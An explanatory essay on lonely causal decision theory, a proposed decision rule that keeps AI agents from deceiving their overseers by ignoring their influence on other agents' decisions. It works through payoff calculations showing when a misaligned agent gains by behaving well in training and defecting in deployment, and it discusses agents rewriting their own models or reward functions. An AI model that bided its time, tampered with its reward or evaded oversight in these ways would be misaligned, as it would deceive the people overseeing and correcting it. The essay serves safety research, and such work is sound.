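# Lonely causal decision theory: an agent that ignores its influence on other agents

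## Causal decision theory, short-sighted agents and deception

Lonely causal decision theory (LCDT) is a rule for choosing actions, meant to give AI agents no reason to deceive the people who oversee them. Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger, who work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), proposed it in August 2021 in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. The rule is called "lonely" because an agent that follows it chooses as though its choice could not affect what any other agent decides. The agent counts its own later self as one of these other agents.

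The rule is otherwise ordinary causal decision theory (CDT), under which an agent should pick the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. LCDT is hard to understand without knowing CDT and the diagrams people usually use to state it.

### Graphs, interventions and the causal rule

A causal graph shows variables as nodes, with arrows from cause to effect. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use one with three nodes. A recommender system chooses whether to show a user political or apolitical posts (D). The posts influence the user's opinions (O), and the posts and opinions together influence how much the user clicks (U). The arrows run from D to O, from D to U and from O to U.

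D is a decision node, which has no value until an agent chooses one. U is a utility node, the quantity the agent tries to make large, and no arrows leave it. O is an ordinary variable whose value depends on its causes and some randomness. Shimi and Hubinger draw a human's decision with the same red rectangle as the AI's, and LCDT relies heavily on these labels. Any node labeled as a decision is an agent node, whoever the agent is. Their utility nodes represent what the agent itself wants, which may differ from the reward it receives in training.

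To work out what would happen if the system showed political posts, one intervenes on D, written do(D = political). Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe this as a kind of surgery on the graph, in which one cuts the arrows into the action's node, sets its value by hand, and lets the change spread along the arrows going out. This may change anything downstream of the action but leaves everything upstream as it was.

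CDT then takes one line. For each available action d, compute

E[U | do(D = d)]

and choose the d for which it is largest. (If the agent has observed something before choosing, that goes behind the bar too.) MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, offer a slogan for it: "Choose the action with the best causal effect."

Some invented numbers show the rule at work. Suppose political posts leave 60% of users with polarised opinions and apolitical posts leave 10%. A polarised user clicks 10 times a day on political posts and 3 times on apolitical ones; a moderate user clicks 2 times and 5 times. Then

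E[U | do(political)] = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8

E[U | do(apolitical)] = 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.8

and a CDT recommender shows politics. But if 10% of users were polarised whatever the system showed them, political posts would bring in only 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 clicks, and the apolitical posts would win. The system's whole reason for showing politics runs through the arrow from D to O, which is to say through changing somebody's mind. Its designers wanted clicks from well-chosen posts and would rather it left people's opinions alone. Nothing in the CDT formula distinguishes between the two routes.

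CDT uses do() instead of ordinary conditional probabilities because an action can be evidence for things it does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. Two isolated people each choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The two think alike and know it, so one's cooperation is strong evidence that the other cooperates too. Evidential decision theory, the main rival to CDT, counts that evidence in favour of cooperating. CDT does not count it, because neither prisoner's choice affects the other's, and so it recommends that each defect. The example is relevant again later because an agent and its own past self are about as alike as two agents can be.

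As Soares and Fallenstein point out, CDT needs a graph in which the agent's action is a single node, but it has no method for extracting such a graph from a world of transistors and neurons. This gap matters more for LCDT than for most uses of CDT, because LCDT also needs each decision by another agent to be a single node.

### Deception as a plan

In this debate, "deception" refers only to behaving well under oversight in order to act differently once oversight is gone. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) had described this worry as "deceptive alignment". In this scenario, training adjusts an AI until it scores well on the trainers' objective, but the AI has ended up with a different objective. It understands that the trainers will alter it if it scores badly, so it scores well while they can still alter it.

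Their toy example is a robot on a three-by-three grid. The trainers want it to go to corner A, but the robot wants to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are two training episodes followed by three deployment episodes, and the trainers can modify the robot only after a training episode. If it goes to B during training, they change its goal and it goes to A in every later episode, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its goal and can reach B in all three deployment episodes. The robot knows all this.

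The robot waits because three is more than one. CDT with an accurate model of the situation also leads it to wait, because waiting has the better effects.

The plan depends on the robot believing that its present behaviour affects both the overseer and what it can do later. Here, its behaviour settles whether the trainers step in, and a robot with a new goal won't go to B. Let k be the number of later episodes in which the robot expects to reach B. If it thinks its current move has no effect on what the trainers do, or no effect on what its later selves do, then k is the same whichever way it goes now. Going to B now is then worth 1 + k and going to A is worth k, so it goes to B, however large k is.

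A robot without those beliefs still wants B, but it heads there in the first training episode, where the trainers can see it and respond. Shimi and Hubinger wanted misbehaviour to be early and open rather than late and hidden. Both beliefs concern influence on an agent's decisions, either the overseer's or the AI's own later ones, and an LCDT agent ignores that influence when it chooses.

The 2019 paper also lists what a system would need to become deceptive: a goal that extends beyond the next update to its parameters, some model of what the training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of modification will eventually end. Hubinger and his co-authors called such deception hypothetical and distinguished whether these conditions are possible from whether they are likely. In 2020 and 2021, the case for worrying about deception was an argument about the incentives of future systems.

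### Excluding deception by excluding more than deception

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* opens by explaining why Shimi and Hubinger gave up on forbidding deceptive behaviour and leaving the AI free to do everything else. Nobody had a good definition of deception to start from. A definition that caught every trick and manipulative policy would have to specify what people really want in so much detail that writing it would come close to solving the alignment problem.

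A definition would not be enough anyway, because somebody has to check whether a given act falls under it, and the checker may have almost no chance of telling. An AI that paints pictures for hire could copy an obscure painting, and finding one to copy is probably easier than finding out that it did. Shimi and Hubinger also point to an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano involving RSA-2048, a huge number that a security company once published as a factoring challenge. A treacherous system could behave well until somebody shows it the factors. It could check them by multiplying, but trainers who can't compute the factors can't run the test that would trigger the bad behaviour. The remaining option is to ban bad behaviours one at a time as people think of them, which still leaves those too complicated for anyone to think of.

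They therefore chose what they call an overapproximation, a property broader than deception, so that ruling it out also rules out deception, along with some harmless behaviour. Airport rules on liquids work similarly. Guards only have to recognise a bottle, not an explosive, but some passengers lose harmless liquids such as shampoo. The broader property should be easier to define than deception, and the loss of useful behaviour should be tolerable.

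Their candidate was myopia, which means not acting for the sake of certain later effects. A deceptive system has to bide its time, and a myopic one won't, because it does whatever is best now. It was hard to specify which later effects the definition should cover, and myopia too had no settled definition.

Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) had supplied much of the background. A partial agent optimises through some channels of influence and ignores others. A good predictor is an example, because when its beliefs and the world disagree, it changes its beliefs and leaves the world alone. CDT is a mild case, since it ignores the channel that runs through the twin. Demski also tentatively suggested that training tends to produce such partiality by default. For example, a neural network could take a small loss on one question to make the next one easier. Training would credit the next answer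 to whichever parts of the network gave it, but count the loss against the parts that did the manipulating, so the manipulation would tend to die out. Demski went on to propose definitions of myopia, but Shimi and Hubinger judged none of them strong enough to prevent deception.

### Two simpler kinds of short sight

The simplest way to make a learner short-sighted is to set its discount rate to zero, so that only the present reward counts. (In reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards, this means multiplying all future reward by a discount factor, γ, of 0.) Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether that works. Their learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self, and its reward depends on what it does now and what it did one step earlier:

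| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 1/2 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. A learner that maximizes only immediate reward should therefore always defect, and Krueger and colleagues count it as failing if it mostly cooperates.

Plain learning algorithms passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The learners still had γ = 0, yet with large populations they often cooperated. One likely reason is that the outer process selects over a longer period than any single learner optimizes for. But cooperation appeared even when selection happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because a learner that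 cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago too, and so its reward is higher. Blind selection then favors cooperation through the same kind of correlation that the twins' argument relies on.

The same effect appeared without an outer process. Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, settled into cooperating about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. A learner that mostly repeats its previous action gets most of its data from two cells of the table, defect after defect (−1/2) and cooperate after cooperate (0). Based on those two cells alone, cooperation looks better. Rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that none of them benefited from its own earlier cooperation, largely removed the effect in these small tests but did not work well in a simulated news recommender.

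These environments are tiny, and the policies in the population experiments consist of a single number, so they have no beliefs or plans. The results do show that a zero in the training objective doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour in the trained policy. In *Open Problems in Myopia*, a post from earlier in 2021, Mark Xu and Hubinger draw the corresponding distinction between myopic training and myopic cognition, and their goal was myopic cognition.

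They also argue that an agent that cares only about the present can still reason its way into acting patiently. Suppose a button gives the agent a reward of 1 now but takes away 10 in the next episode. A short-sighted agent ought to press it. But if the agent believes its predecessor thinks as it does, it may reason that if it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too. Refraining then looks better than pressing by 9. A CDT agent would still press, since its choice can't affect its predecessor. CDT doesn't help, however, when the agent is unsure of the time. Suppose the button instead takes 10 from every agent that exists after step 1,000, and the agent doesn't know which step it is at. If it assigns more than a 10% chance to being past step 1,000, it expects to lose more than the 1 it gains, so it refrains purely for the sake of its present reward. An AI that can't tell training from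 deployment is in a similar position.

The other simple proposal was a fixed time horizon, which limits how far ahead the AI plans. Shimi and Hubinger thought this would help, but objected that nobody knows where to set the limit. In the grid example, a robot in its first episode gains by waiting if its horizon covers four episodes, but not if it covers three. That threshold depends on the length of training, which the example sets at two episodes. For a real system under oversight of uncertain length, a horizon short enough to be safe may leave the AI too stupid to compete with others, and a longer one risks deception. Even a well-chosen limit fails under uncertainty about the time, for the same reason as with the button.

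Xu and Hubinger had suggested building short-sightedness into the decision rule with a "dumb decision theory". Its agents would defect against their own copies, break bargains with agents they can't causally affect, never wonder which moment they are in, refuse to give up anything to benefit an earlier self that might be simulating them, and never turn themselves into agents of a smarter kind. They thought CDT already did most of this. It fails on the last item, because a CDT agent can often see that it would do better with a different decision theory, and will rewrite itself to use one. It also waits in cases like the grid, where the benefits of waiting are entirely causal. Shimi and Hubinger try to fix both problems by making the agent disregard any effect of its action that has to pass through an agent's decision, without limiting how far ahead it may look.

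## How the agent rewrites its causal model before choosing

An LCDT agent uses two causal models. The world model is its best account of its surroundings, and in it the agent's actions influence people and other AIs as they do in reality. The decision model is an altered copy that the agent makes anew for each decision and uses only for that decision.

### The steps

The agent starts with a world model in which the agent nodes are labelled. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* includes these labels in its description of each problem, but a model that an AI learned for itself might lack them.

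Next, the agent follows every path of arrows from its present decision, D, to any other agent node, and cuts the last link. For example, if the agent speaks to a person, the sound reaches the person's ear, and the person then decides what to do. The agent cuts the link between the ear and the person's decision. In the decision model, the ear still picks up the sound, but the person's decision no longer depends on it. The agent cuts the links to its own later decisions in the same way.

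The agent keeps every other arrow in its model. Causes that it doesn't control, such as the weather, still have arrows into the person's decision, and that decision still has arrows to whatever it affects. Links between two other people also stay. Shimi and Hubinger considered a variant that removes the links between other people as well, but rejected it because an agent using it couldn't model how other agents deal with each other.

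A decision that has lost one of its causes needs something in its place, or the model can't say what the person will do. Shimi and Hubinger fill the gap with a self-prior, a fixed set of probabilities s(d) that the agent assigns to its own possible decisions. For each cut node A, the agent works out what A would be after each thing it might do, and averages the results with the self-prior as weights:

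Q(A) = Σ_d s(d) P(A | do(D = d))

P belongs to the world model and Q to the decision model. If A has other causes that survive the cut, the agent takes a separate average for each of their values. The sum runs over every value of D, so Q(A) is the same whichever action the agent picks. Shimi interprets this to mean that the person already has some idea of what the agent will do, and nothing the agent does now can change it.

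Finally, the agent chooses as a CDT agent would, but in the decision model. It picks the d that maximises

E_Q[U | do(D = d)]

### Asking someone to open a door

To illustrate the averaging, suppose an agent wants to get into a building. It can ask a person inside to open the door, which is worth 10 if the door opens and 0 if it doesn't, or walk round to another entrance, which is worth 6 whatever the person does. The person opens the door with probability 0.9 if asked and 0.1 if not.

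A CDT agent values asking at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and walking at 6, so it asks.

An LCDT agent first cuts the link from its request to the person's decision. If its self-prior puts probability 0.5 on asking, then

Q(opens) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

and asking is worth 5. The agent walks round. More generally, with probability s on asking, Q(opens) is 0.1 + 0.8s and asking is worth 1 + 8s. That exceeds 6 once s is above 0.625, so an agent which already thinks it will probably ask does ask. At s = 1 its figures are the same as the CDT agent's.

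Even then, the LCDT agent asks only because asking leaves it standing in the right place when the door opens, which it expects to happen whether or not it asks. Suppose it has a third option, to stand at the door and say nothing. A CDT agent values that option at 1. An LCDT agent values it the same as asking, because in its model the person's decision has the same distribution either way. If speaking takes any effort, the LCDT agent will stand there in silence.

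### When the self-prior matters

Shimi and Hubinger admit that they don't know how an agent should compute its self-prior. This didn't trouble them much, because the self-prior doesn't affect the choices in their test problems. They say it can affect a choice only if the agent can influence some later node by a path with no other agent on it, and some agent downstream of the decision also influences that node.

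The door meets both conditions. The agent's position directly affects its payoff, because the agent has to be at the door to use it, and the person's decision also affects the payoff.

If there is no other entrance and the agent will stay at the door regardless, it chooses only between asking and keeping quiet. Its choice can then affect the outcome only through the person. Both options are worth 10 × Q(opens), so the agent is indifferent between them. The self-prior changes that value, but by the same amount for both options. This is the case the authors concede when they write that an LCDT agent "cannot even ask a human to open a door for it". If instead the door is automatic and the person is just standing nearby, the person's decision doesn't affect the payoff and Q drops out of the sum.

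The two conditions are necessary but not sufficient for the self-prior to affect the choice. Suppose an open door is worth 10 to the agent wherever the agent is (a parcel gets delivered, say), and walking round is worth another 6. Both conditions hold, but walking round is better by 6 at every value of s. The value of the agent's own move must also depend on what the other agent does.

### What the agent leaves in place

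An LCDT agent has no planning horizon, so it gives full weight to anything it can bring about in ten years' time through a chain of purely physical effects.

An LCDT agent can even make plans that need its own later cooperation. Shimi and Hubinger give the example of an agent that starts building a paperclip factory. The agent can't treat its next decision as something it controls, but it can treat the half-built factory that way because the factory isn't an agent. The factory's eventual output depends on both the start the agent makes now and what it does later. If starting a factory reduces utility by 1 and finishing it adds 10, the agent starts if it thinks its later self is more than 10% likely to continue. One commenter suggested preventing this with a self-prior under which the agent always expects to do nothing after its current action, but worried that such an agent wouldn't think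 anything through either, since serious thinking also takes many steps. Shimi agreed that this was a fair concern for an LCDT agent meant to solve problems directly.

The cuts also don't affect agents that aren't downstream of the decision, including those that move at the same time. If the person has already opened the door, the LCDT agent sees this and walks in. Koen Holtman, who had worked on similar designs, tried to illustrate the self-prior with a robot shooting at goal from so close that the goalkeeper has to commit before seeing where the ball goes. A commenter pointed out that this goalkeeper's move isn't an effect of the kick, so there is nothing to cut and the robot reasons exactly like a CDT agent. Holtman agreed. The self-prior applies only if the goalkeeper remembers earlier kicks and learns from them, because then each kick affects how the goalkeeper responds to later ones.

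The rewrite doesn't affect learning either. When the agent does ask and the door opens, it raises its estimate that people open doors when asked. That estimate sits in the world model, which keeps all its links, and the next decision model starts from the improved version. This is a large part of Shimi and Hubinger's case that LCDT needn't make an AI stupid, because an agent that couldn't learn how its actions affect people would have a badly wrong picture of any world with people in it. The defence is limited, though, since the agent can know that asking works nine times in ten and still walk round instead of asking.

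### Holtman's translation

In his comments on the proposal, Holtman gave LCDT a more exact form, using a framework he had published seven months earlier in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021). Each agent in the framework has two diagrams, one of the learning world, where the agent acts and gathers observations, and one of the planning world, which is a model inside the agent's computer. The agent finds the best action in the planning world and then performs it in the learning world. A counterfactual planner's planning world is deliberately wrong, whereas most designers want the planning world to be as accurate as possible. In one of Holtman's designs, for example, pressing the agent's stop button has no effect in the planning world, so the agent has no direct reason to prevent anyone from pressing it.

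In these terms, an LCDT agent is a counterfactual planner. Its decision model is the planning world, which is deliberately inaccurate because it omits the agent's influence on other agents' decisions.

The translation needs diagrams with arrows into decision nodes, because LCDT cuts those arrows. Many ways of drawing decision problems omit them, but the causal influence diagrams that Everitt and his co-authors use include them. In these diagrams, an arrow into a decision shows what the decider knows at the time. Holtman interprets both of LCDT's models as fully specified versions of such diagrams, in which a function determines each ordinary node's value from its causes and some random input.

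A theorem from Everitt and colleagues applies to LCDT in this form. They define an "instrumental control incentive", which captures whether an agent would use its decision to control some variable X. Suppose X responded to one action while everything else responded to another. The agent has this incentive over X if changing the action that X responds to could change the agent's expected utility. They prove that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision D through X to the utility node U. The path is necessary because if no path runs from D to X, X takes the same value whatever the agent does, and if no path runs from X to U, the value of X doesn't affect utility.

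In the door example, the world model has such a path, from the request through the person's decision to the payoff. The decision model lacks the link from the request to the person's decision. So the LCDT agent has no instrumental control incentive over that decision, or over any other agent node, whatever the probabilities in the model are. This guarantee covers only what the agent would use as a means. Everitt and colleagues note that their definition ignores side effects, and that an agent may still push people in a particular direction while pursuing something else.

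Holtman also describes the result as indifference, linking it to earlier work on making an AI indifferent to whether people switch it off. Shimi and Hubinger had said only that there might be a connection. Holtman's paper formally defines an agent as indifferent to a node if its expected utility stays the same whatever distribution is assigned to that node. The door agent doesn't meet this definition, because it would expect more utility if the person always opened the door than if they never did, even though it sees no way to affect what the person does.

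Holtman found that the definition of LCDT leaves several things open, including where the world model comes from. A programmer could write it by hand, as Shimi and Hubinger do in their examples, a machine learning system could produce it, or the two could be combined. In a learned model, a single node might represent a large part of the environment, including both people and conveyor belts, and someone would have to split it before LCDT could cut the right link. Holtman thought even an imperfect split would suppress some manipulation.

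Another unspecified detail is whether the self-prior can depend on what has happened up to the moment of choice. Suppose the agent asks for help 90% of the time when it is carrying something heavy and 20% of the time otherwise. If the self-prior can reflect this, the agent computes Q(opens) = 0.82 and asks when it is loaded, and computes 0.26 and walks when it is not. If the self-prior must be a fixed number, say 0.5, the agent walks in both cases. Holtman regards this freedom as a setting that designers could tune, trading some usefulness for stronger suppression of manipulation. It becomes harder to manage when there are many decisions, because averaging over ten later decisions means adding ten more sub-diagrams to show what each decision would depend on.

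### Other places to cut

Holtman suggested that it might be simpler to keep the arrows into later agents' nodes and cut the arrows out of them. A designer would add a new node for each of these agents, with a probability distribution over what that agent will do, and connect it to everything the original node used to affect. In the door example, the real person still reacts to being asked, but the payoff now depends on the new node, which gives a 50% chance that the door is opened.

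If the stand-in has the same distribution that LCDT would use, the agent makes the same choice as under LCDT. But a designer can build the stand-in without a self-prior, using any information available before the decision, including how often this person has opened doors. Holtman found this version easier to picture than averaging over a prior.

Holtman's paper has a close parallel. An agent makes paperclips, and people can enter a new reward function into a terminal if the old one turns out badly. One action makes ten paperclips. Another uses the terminal to enter a function that pays out 10^10000 whatever happens. An agent with an accurate planning world chooses the terminal. Holtman re-routes the arrows so that every reward in the planning world comes from the original function. Tampering then earns no immediate reward and doesn't affect later rewards, so the agent makes paperclips. Here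 the agent can still see that it could change the terminal's signal, but nothing it values depends on that signal.

The idea of filling a cut with an average over possible actions is older than LCDT. Jessica Taylor and Chris Olah, in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), wanted an AI to maximise its reward while ignoring any effect it had on the program that computes the reward. A follow-up, *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, makes the ignored variable artificially independent of the action and points out that this requires an implicit probability distribution over actions. LCDT's self-prior is such a distribution.

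*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises the approach. It calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately acting on it. Examples include a person's political beliefs and the code that computes an AI's reward. The paper's agent maximises only the part of its effect on reward that doesn't pass through anything delicate. LCDT is similar, but it excludes effects that pass through other agents' decisions, whether or not those decisions are delicate.

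They compare several ways of filling in the delicate part. The designer can work out what would happen under some trusted default policy, use a rule for how that part of the world tends to change by itself, or freeze it as it is now. Applied to the door, with an invented record of the person opening it on three days in ten, these give:

| How the agent predicts the person's decision | Chance the door opens | Value of asking | Choice |
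|---|---|---|---|
| No cut (CDT) | 0.9 | 9 | Ask |
| Self-prior of 0.5 on asking (LCDT) | 0.5 | 5 | Walk |
| Default policy of never asking | 0.1 | 1 | Walk |
| Rule based on past days | 0.3 | 3 | Walk |
| Door stays shut, as now | 0 | 0 | Walk |

A default policy of always asking would bring back the CDT answer. The self-prior is in effect a default policy based on the agent's own guess about itself. Farquhar and colleagues require that the filled-in value not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, because otherwise the incentive returns.

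They also tested the method in the simulated news recommender that Krueger's team had built, treating users' preferences as delicate but allowing the agent to try to influence their loyalty to the service. All three ways of filling in slowed the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. But preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users grow fonder of whatever they see. The experiment is small, and it concerns beliefs and tastes, whereas LCDT concerns decisions. It does suggest that designers can build cuts of this kind with little extra training time or loss of accuracy, and that an agent can still change people when it has no incentive to do so.

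In a counterfactual oracle, the causal chain is cut at the opposite end. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions about the future. If it is rewarded for accuracy, it has a reason to give answers that make themselves true. For example, when asked whether a bank will fail, it might say yes and start the run that brings the bank down. In Holtman's version, the people in the planning world always see a blank screen, so the oracle looks for the answer that best matches what happens when nobody reads it.

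This method breaks the first link, between the oracle's answer and its readers, whereas LCDT breaks the last one, between what reaches a person and what that person decides. A designer who breaks the first link needs to know only where the oracle's output leaves the machine, and doesn't have to find every agent in the world. But the oracle then can't plan to achieve anything through its output, even by purely physical means, so the method suits systems whose only task is to match a prediction to an outcome. An LCDT agent can still plan to build a bridge, as long as it doesn't need to persuade anyone to help.

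### A false belief or a limited concern

Shimi and Hubinger's wording often makes LCDT sound like a false belief about the world. They say the agent "assumes" that other agents' decisions are independent of its own, and they write in their conclusion of the agent "believing" that it can't influence them. This wording invites the objection, made by one commenter, that an agent clever enough to build a causal model would surely notice the missing links and put them back.

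Hubinger replied that the agent should know those links exist, but "it just shouldn't care about that". On this reading, LCDT describes what the agent is trying to do. It wants good outcomes, but doesn't count any that it would have to bring about through another agent's decision. Shimi added that the agent chooses using only the truncated graph. Its world model still includes the missing links, but the final calculation doesn't use them.

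The arithmetic is the same on either reading. For the door, one can write the value of an action as

E_Q[U | do(D = d)] = Σ_a Q(a) E_P[U | do(D = d, A = a)]

where a is what the person does. The left side looks like an expected utility under a false belief. On the right, every prediction about what follows from the two decisions comes from the accurate model P, and Q serves only as a set of weights in the agent's objective. Both give 5 for asking. The readings come apart over what could undo the behaviour. Evidence corrects a false belief, and an agent that relied on one would become less safe as it learned more. No amount of evidence that people open doors when asked gives an agent a reason to start caring about its influence on them.

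Holtman considered a similar objection to his own designs, that a sufficiently intelligent agent would see its safety mechanisms standing in the way of its reward and remove them. He replied that this confuses the agent in the planning world with the real agent in the learning world, since only the planning-world agent has that reward function. The real agent can be given a goal too, by defining a reward of 1 for doing exactly what its policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, which makes its behaviour perfectly rational.

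That shows an agent can behave this way without contradiction. But the same trick works for any behaviour, so it isn't evidence that a system trained to be capable would develop LCDT's odd pattern of concern, or keep it through further training.

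## What it chooses in the test problems

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* tests the rule on small invented decision problems, worked by hand. Shimi and Hubinger started with classic decision theory puzzles, but dropped them because the answers didn't show how much usefulness an agent gives up to avoid deception. Most of the replacement problems have an obvious right answer for a competent agent, and LCDT should find it. In two others, an agent with accurate beliefs does best by biding its time, and LCDT should avoid doing that.

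### Imitation and approval

In the simplest problem, a human and the agent each choose action a or b, and the agent gets 1 if the choices match and 0 if they don't. The agent knows that the human picks a with probability 1/4 and b with probability 3/4. Its expected payoff is 0.25 for a and 0.75 for b, so it should always pick b. CDT picks b, and so does LCDT, because the agent's choice doesn't affect the human's and there is no causal link for LCDT to cut.

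A more ambitious version replaces the human with HCH, an idealised process in which a human answers a question by consulting copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. Shimi and Hubinger mainly intended LCDT for this use. The problem has the same structure as before, and both rules choose the answer HCH is most likely to give.

The approval problems also offer a choice between a and b, but here people want a. In one version, a calculation with no person involved returns 1 if the agent chooses a and 0 otherwise. CDT and LCDT both choose a. In the other version, a human sees the action and then approves or disapproves. CDT still chooses a. LCDT cuts the link from the agent's action to the human's decision, so a and b have the same value, and the agent has no reason to choose a even if it knows for certain that the human approves only of a. Shimi and Hubinger accept this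 as a real loss of capability.

### Adding a chance to self-modify

Each of these problems also has a version in which the agent can first change the algorithm that will make its later choice. The wanted behaviour is to leave the algorithm alone and then make the same choice as in the original version, because short-sightedness is of little use if the agent removes it at the first opportunity.

CDT passes on self-modification in the imitation and approval problems. Self-modification can affect the payoff there only by changing the later choice, and a CDT algorithm will already make the best choice, so no rewrite can improve on 0.75 in the imitation problem or 1 in the approval problem.

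CDT fails when it has to imitate HCH. The agent runs a model of HCH inside itself, and in this version self-modification can also alter the humans in that model. Suppose the model gives b with probability 3/4. If the agent rewrites the model so that it always gives b, the agent's chance of matching its output rises from 3/4 to 1. A CDT agent therefore rewrites the model and scores perfectly, but the model it matches is no longer HCH.

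An LCDT agent cuts the links to its own later decision and to the simulated humans, because the diagram labels them as agents. It then sees neither benefit nor harm in self-modification. Shimi and Hubinger assume that an indifferent agent does whatever takes the least effort, which is nothing. That is reasonable if self-modification takes a little effort and has no other effects, but the decision rule doesn't guarantee it, and a small side benefit would lead the agent to self-modify. The result also depends on the labels. If the model of HCH were unlabelled machinery, an LCDT agent would tamper with it just as a CDT agent does.

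Holtman couldn't easily see how to extend these diagrams to an agent that makes many decisions over time, because the usual ways of drawing self-modification would then need many extra nodes, so he left self-modification out of his own safety analysis. It is harder to say whether an LCDT agent would keep using LCDT outside these diagrams.

### Failing early to win later

Iterated imitation, the first of the two problems about deception, has N rounds. In each of the first N − 1 rounds, the agent knows what the human will do and gets 1 for matching it. A match in the last round is worth a larger amount, K. If the agent failed to match the human in every earlier round, the human copies the agent in the last one, which guarantees a match. If the agent matched even once, the human picks at random.

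An honest agent matches in every early round and has an even chance in the last, so it expects

(N − 1) + K/2

An agent that deliberately fails all the early rounds gets exactly K. Subtracting, deliberate failure pays when K/2 is more than N − 1, that is, when

K > 2(N − 1)

Shimi and Hubinger set K = 2N. Honest play is then worth 2N − 1 and the deceptive plan 2N, a difference of 1 for any number of rounds. With five rounds, for example, the honest agent expects 4 + 5 = 9 and the deceptive one gets 10.

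A CDT agent chooses one round at a time, so it will fail the first round only if it expects its later selves to keep failing, which it can. If it has failed every round before round i, playing honestly from there is worth (N − i) + K/2, while continuing with the plan to keep failing is worth K. With K = 2N, the plan is better by i. Its advantage is smallest in round one, where it is 1, and grows with each round the agent has sacrificed, so CDT follows the plan to the end.

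An LCDT agent cuts the links from its present choice to its own later choices and to the human's. As with the robot on the grid, its expected later gain then doesn't depend on what it does now, so it takes the 1 for matching, however large K is. In the last round the human chooses at random and either action will do, which is the behaviour Shimi and Hubinger asked for.

### Deciding when to defect

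In the other problem, called the (N,M)-deception problem, an agent can't tell training from deployment. It goes through up to N training steps, each with an overseer, and then up to M deployment steps without one. It forgets each step after leaving it. At every step it can cooperate or defect. Defecting in training gives the agent 1 and ends the run, and defecting in deployment gives it 4. Cooperating gives it nothing and moves it to the next step, so an agent that cooperates to the end gets 0.

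The desired answer here is to defect every time, even though an aligned AI would always cooperate. These payoffs describe an AI that gains only by defecting, so it is misaligned from the start and the only open question is when it will show it. Shimi and Hubinger want it to defect in training, where people can catch it.

Take the (1,1) case, with one training step and one deployment step. The agent can't tell the steps apart, so it has to use the same probability of defecting, p, at both. It defects in training with probability p, and gets through training and then defects with probability (1 − p)p. The policy is worth

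p × 1 + (1 − p)p × 4 = 5p − 4p²

Always defecting is worth 1 and never defecting is worth 0. The best policy is to defect with probability p = 5/8, which is worth 25/16, or about 1.56.

Shimi and Hubinger write that most analyses of the (1,1) version put the probability of defecting at 1/3, but this figure is wrong for the payoffs they state. Defecting with probability 1/3 would then have an expected payoff of only about 1.22. The 1/3 comes from the absent-minded driver, the puzzle they adapted.

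### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine someone in a bar planning the drive home. Home is off the second motorway exit (worth 4). The first exit leads to a disastrous area (0), and a driver who misses both ends up in a motel (1). The exits look the same, and the driver won't remember whether one has already gone by. If the driver takes each exit with probability p, the plan is worth

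4p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 2p − 3p²

The expected payoff is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 4/3. In the driver's problem, turning off too early gives a payoff of 0 and never turning off gives 1. The deception problem swaps these two payoffs, so defecting early is less bad and the best probability of defecting is higher.

The driver's problem is well known because the driver seems to have reason to abandon the best plan partway through. Suppose the driver can't randomise. Always exiting is worth 0 and never exiting is worth 1, so the best plan is to stay on the road. But on reaching an intersection, the driver thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting is worth half of 4, or 2. The driver has learned nothing new and values each destination as before, yet now prefers to exit.

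Randomising doesn't solve the problem. A driver following the 1/3 plan reaches the second intersection two-thirds as often as the first, and so assigns a probability of 3/5 to being at the first. If the driver could now choose a new probability for the rest of the trip, they would choose 2/3. The only probability the driver wouldn't want to revise this way is 5/9, which isn't the best plan.

That calculation assumes that the driver's decision at this intersection will also apply at the next. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider the opposite assumption, that a "twin-self" will decide at the next intersection and will stick to 1/3 whatever the driver does now. Exiting and staying on are then both worth 8/5, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein found both assumptions intuitive but neither universally valid. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded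 Driver* that the considerations at the bar and on the road do differ, but that there is no paradox.

The twin-self assumption suits CDT because choosing to exit in one place doesn't cause anyone to exit in another. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe this approach as CDT combined with "generalised thirding", a rule that makes an agent's confidence that it is in a given situation proportional to how often it expects to be in that situation. Under this rule, a CDT agent can settle on the best policy it could have fixed in advance.

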